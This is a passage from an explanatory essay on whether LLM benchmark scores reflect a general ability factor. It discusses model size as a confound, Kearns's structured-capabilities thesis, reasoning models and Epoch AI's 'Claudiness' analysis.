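An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. A single component then accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.8) / 3, or about 87%, of the variation. Now suppose each test also correlates with model size at *s*. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

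(0.8 − *s*²) / (1 − *s*²).

| Correlation of each test with size (invented) | Correlation between tests after removing size | Share of variation for one component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 87% |
| 0.54 | 0.72 | 81% |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 74% |
| 0.85 | 0.28 | 52% |

In the last row, most of the apparent link between the tests came from model size. The component's share falls only to 52% because three unrelated tests would still give a share of 33%. With a correlation of 0.54, removing size makes little difference.

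Estimates of how strongly ability correlates with model size vary. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Burnell and colleagues found that the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. But parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, because a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one.

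### Kearns's test of the size explanation

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for model size. This Oxford master's thesis, made public in February 2026, uses a much larger sample of 4,395 models, all scored on the same 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. That benchmark is a set of difficult problems that includes spotting sarcasm, judging causes and tracking objects as people swap them.

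Correcting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The eigenvalue of the largest dimension, which measures how much variation that dimension accounts for, fell by a fifth. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but much of it remains. The drop is much smaller than in the last row of the invented example.

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model with three parts:

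1. A model's size affects several underlying abilities, though other things affect them too.
2. The abilities affect the scores on each task, with some error for the peculiarities of that task.
3. The link between abilities and scores follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing. On a question with five options, for example, the curve starts at 20%.

When Kearns used an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. When he used the structured model, which included size, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, the next for 36% and another for 14%. He concluded from this that the dominant factor was an illusion.

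His own results do not support that conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor had split before he added size, so the curve seems to have caused the change. Adding size improved two measures that balance accuracy against complexity, but slightly worsened the other measures of fit.

Kearns also tested his method by hiding one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He fitted a prediction rule to the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task and used it to predict the highest 20%. The table compares his method with the components that Ruan and colleagues use and with model size alone.

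| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the hidden tasks |
|---|---|
| Kearns's structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's method beat the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of its advantage came from a single task. Both methods predicted better than model size alone on all 19 tasks. If scores on other tests were only a stand-in for size, they should not have predicted so much better than size did.

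### Size as a cause of general ability

Another reply to the objection is that model size might produce general ability, in which case controlling for size would remove part of what researchers are looking for. Similarly, people with more muscle can usually both lift and throw better. The link between lifting and throwing weakens among people with equal muscle, but that doesn't mean strength isn't real.

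Some experimental evidence supports this reply. Ilić and Gignac cite work in which researchers trained versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters and gave them 27 tests. Performance improved with size, though not at the same rate on every test. Because the researchers changed the size themselves, this is better evidence that size causes the improvement than a correlation across models from different companies.

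It is still unclear what improves when a model gets larger. Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that human test scores could correlate without a single general ability, if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them. A larger model might likewise have one better general skill or thousands of better small ones. Kearns's method cannot settle this either, because his data, as he acknowledges, do not allow conclusions about causes.

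A reading score could help to predict a model's other abilities even if reading ability doesn't produce them, as a barometer helps to predict storms. The score would be especially useful when a company keeps a model's size secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Someone who already knows the size, the release date and several other scores will learn much less from it.

A correlation between reading scores and other abilities across models is a poor guide to any one model that developers have trained for the reading test. For example, Pham and colleagues trained a small model on claims about books, and it improved much more on similar claims than on NoCha. Its high score on those similar claims was therefore weaker evidence of other abilities than the same score from a model without that training.

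### Related models and saturated tests

Many of the models in these studies are not independent. Developers often take an existing model and train it a little further, so dozens of models may share most of their abilities. If a study tested 200 variants of two models, one good and one poor, nearly all the test scores would correlate strongly, even though the comparison would really have only two cases. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of the models on their original list to reduce this problem, but models with different names can still have the same origin.

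Different companies train their models on much of the same internet text. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this could produce correlations between tests without any shared way of solving problems. A model whose training data cover more of the internet may do better at both history and programming because it has seen more of each.

Saturated tests can hide a correlation between reading and other abilities. Once every leading model scores above 90% on a reading test, the remaining differences may come mostly from luck and faulty answer keys, and they will correlate poorly with anything else. A low correlation then doesn't show that reading has become separate from other abilities, and researchers need a harder reading test to find out whether it has.

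Correlations between benchmarks also depend on when the models were released. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Its scores for the long-story test Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024. If that test correlates less with others, the narrower range of release dates could be the reason.

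### Reasoning models and newer tests

Models that reason at length before answering may have weakened the general factor. Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped the models by period. For each period, he used the models with complete scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models with complete scores | Share of variation for the largest component |
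|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that these models improved most on problems that require a long search for an answer, while other models remained strong at recalling information. If so, a test of reading for facts would now be a poorer guide to reasoning than it was in 2023.

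Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer accepts, and replacing one could change the figure considerably. Newer models are also closer together in general ability, which by itself would weaken the correlations. None of the four tests is mainly about reading, so the figures are not direct evidence of how reading relates to other abilities.

Epoch AI has looked at newer and more varied tests. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. A separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models up to GPT-5. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and all the large benchmark weights in it were positive. This share is smaller than in most of the earlier studies, though Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

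A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from chance, was associated with good performance on agent tasks and poor performance on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks the pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company had concentrated on coding agents.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large general component, and both would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

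If the deep explanation is right, a model that reads better should also do better on tasks that nobody has thought to train it for. If the contingent explanation is right, a reading score is evidence only of abilities that developers have been improving at the same time, and the correlation could disappear when they change their priorities. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence, although such training might also improve other skills.

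Researchers could decide between them by finding an unusual test that no developer had prepared for and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the models saw in training. ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, was a good candidate at its release, but the leading models all scored so close to zero that the results could hardly correlate with anything. Scores have since spread out, so researchers could now make the comparison, but developers have also had time to prepare their models for games of that kind.
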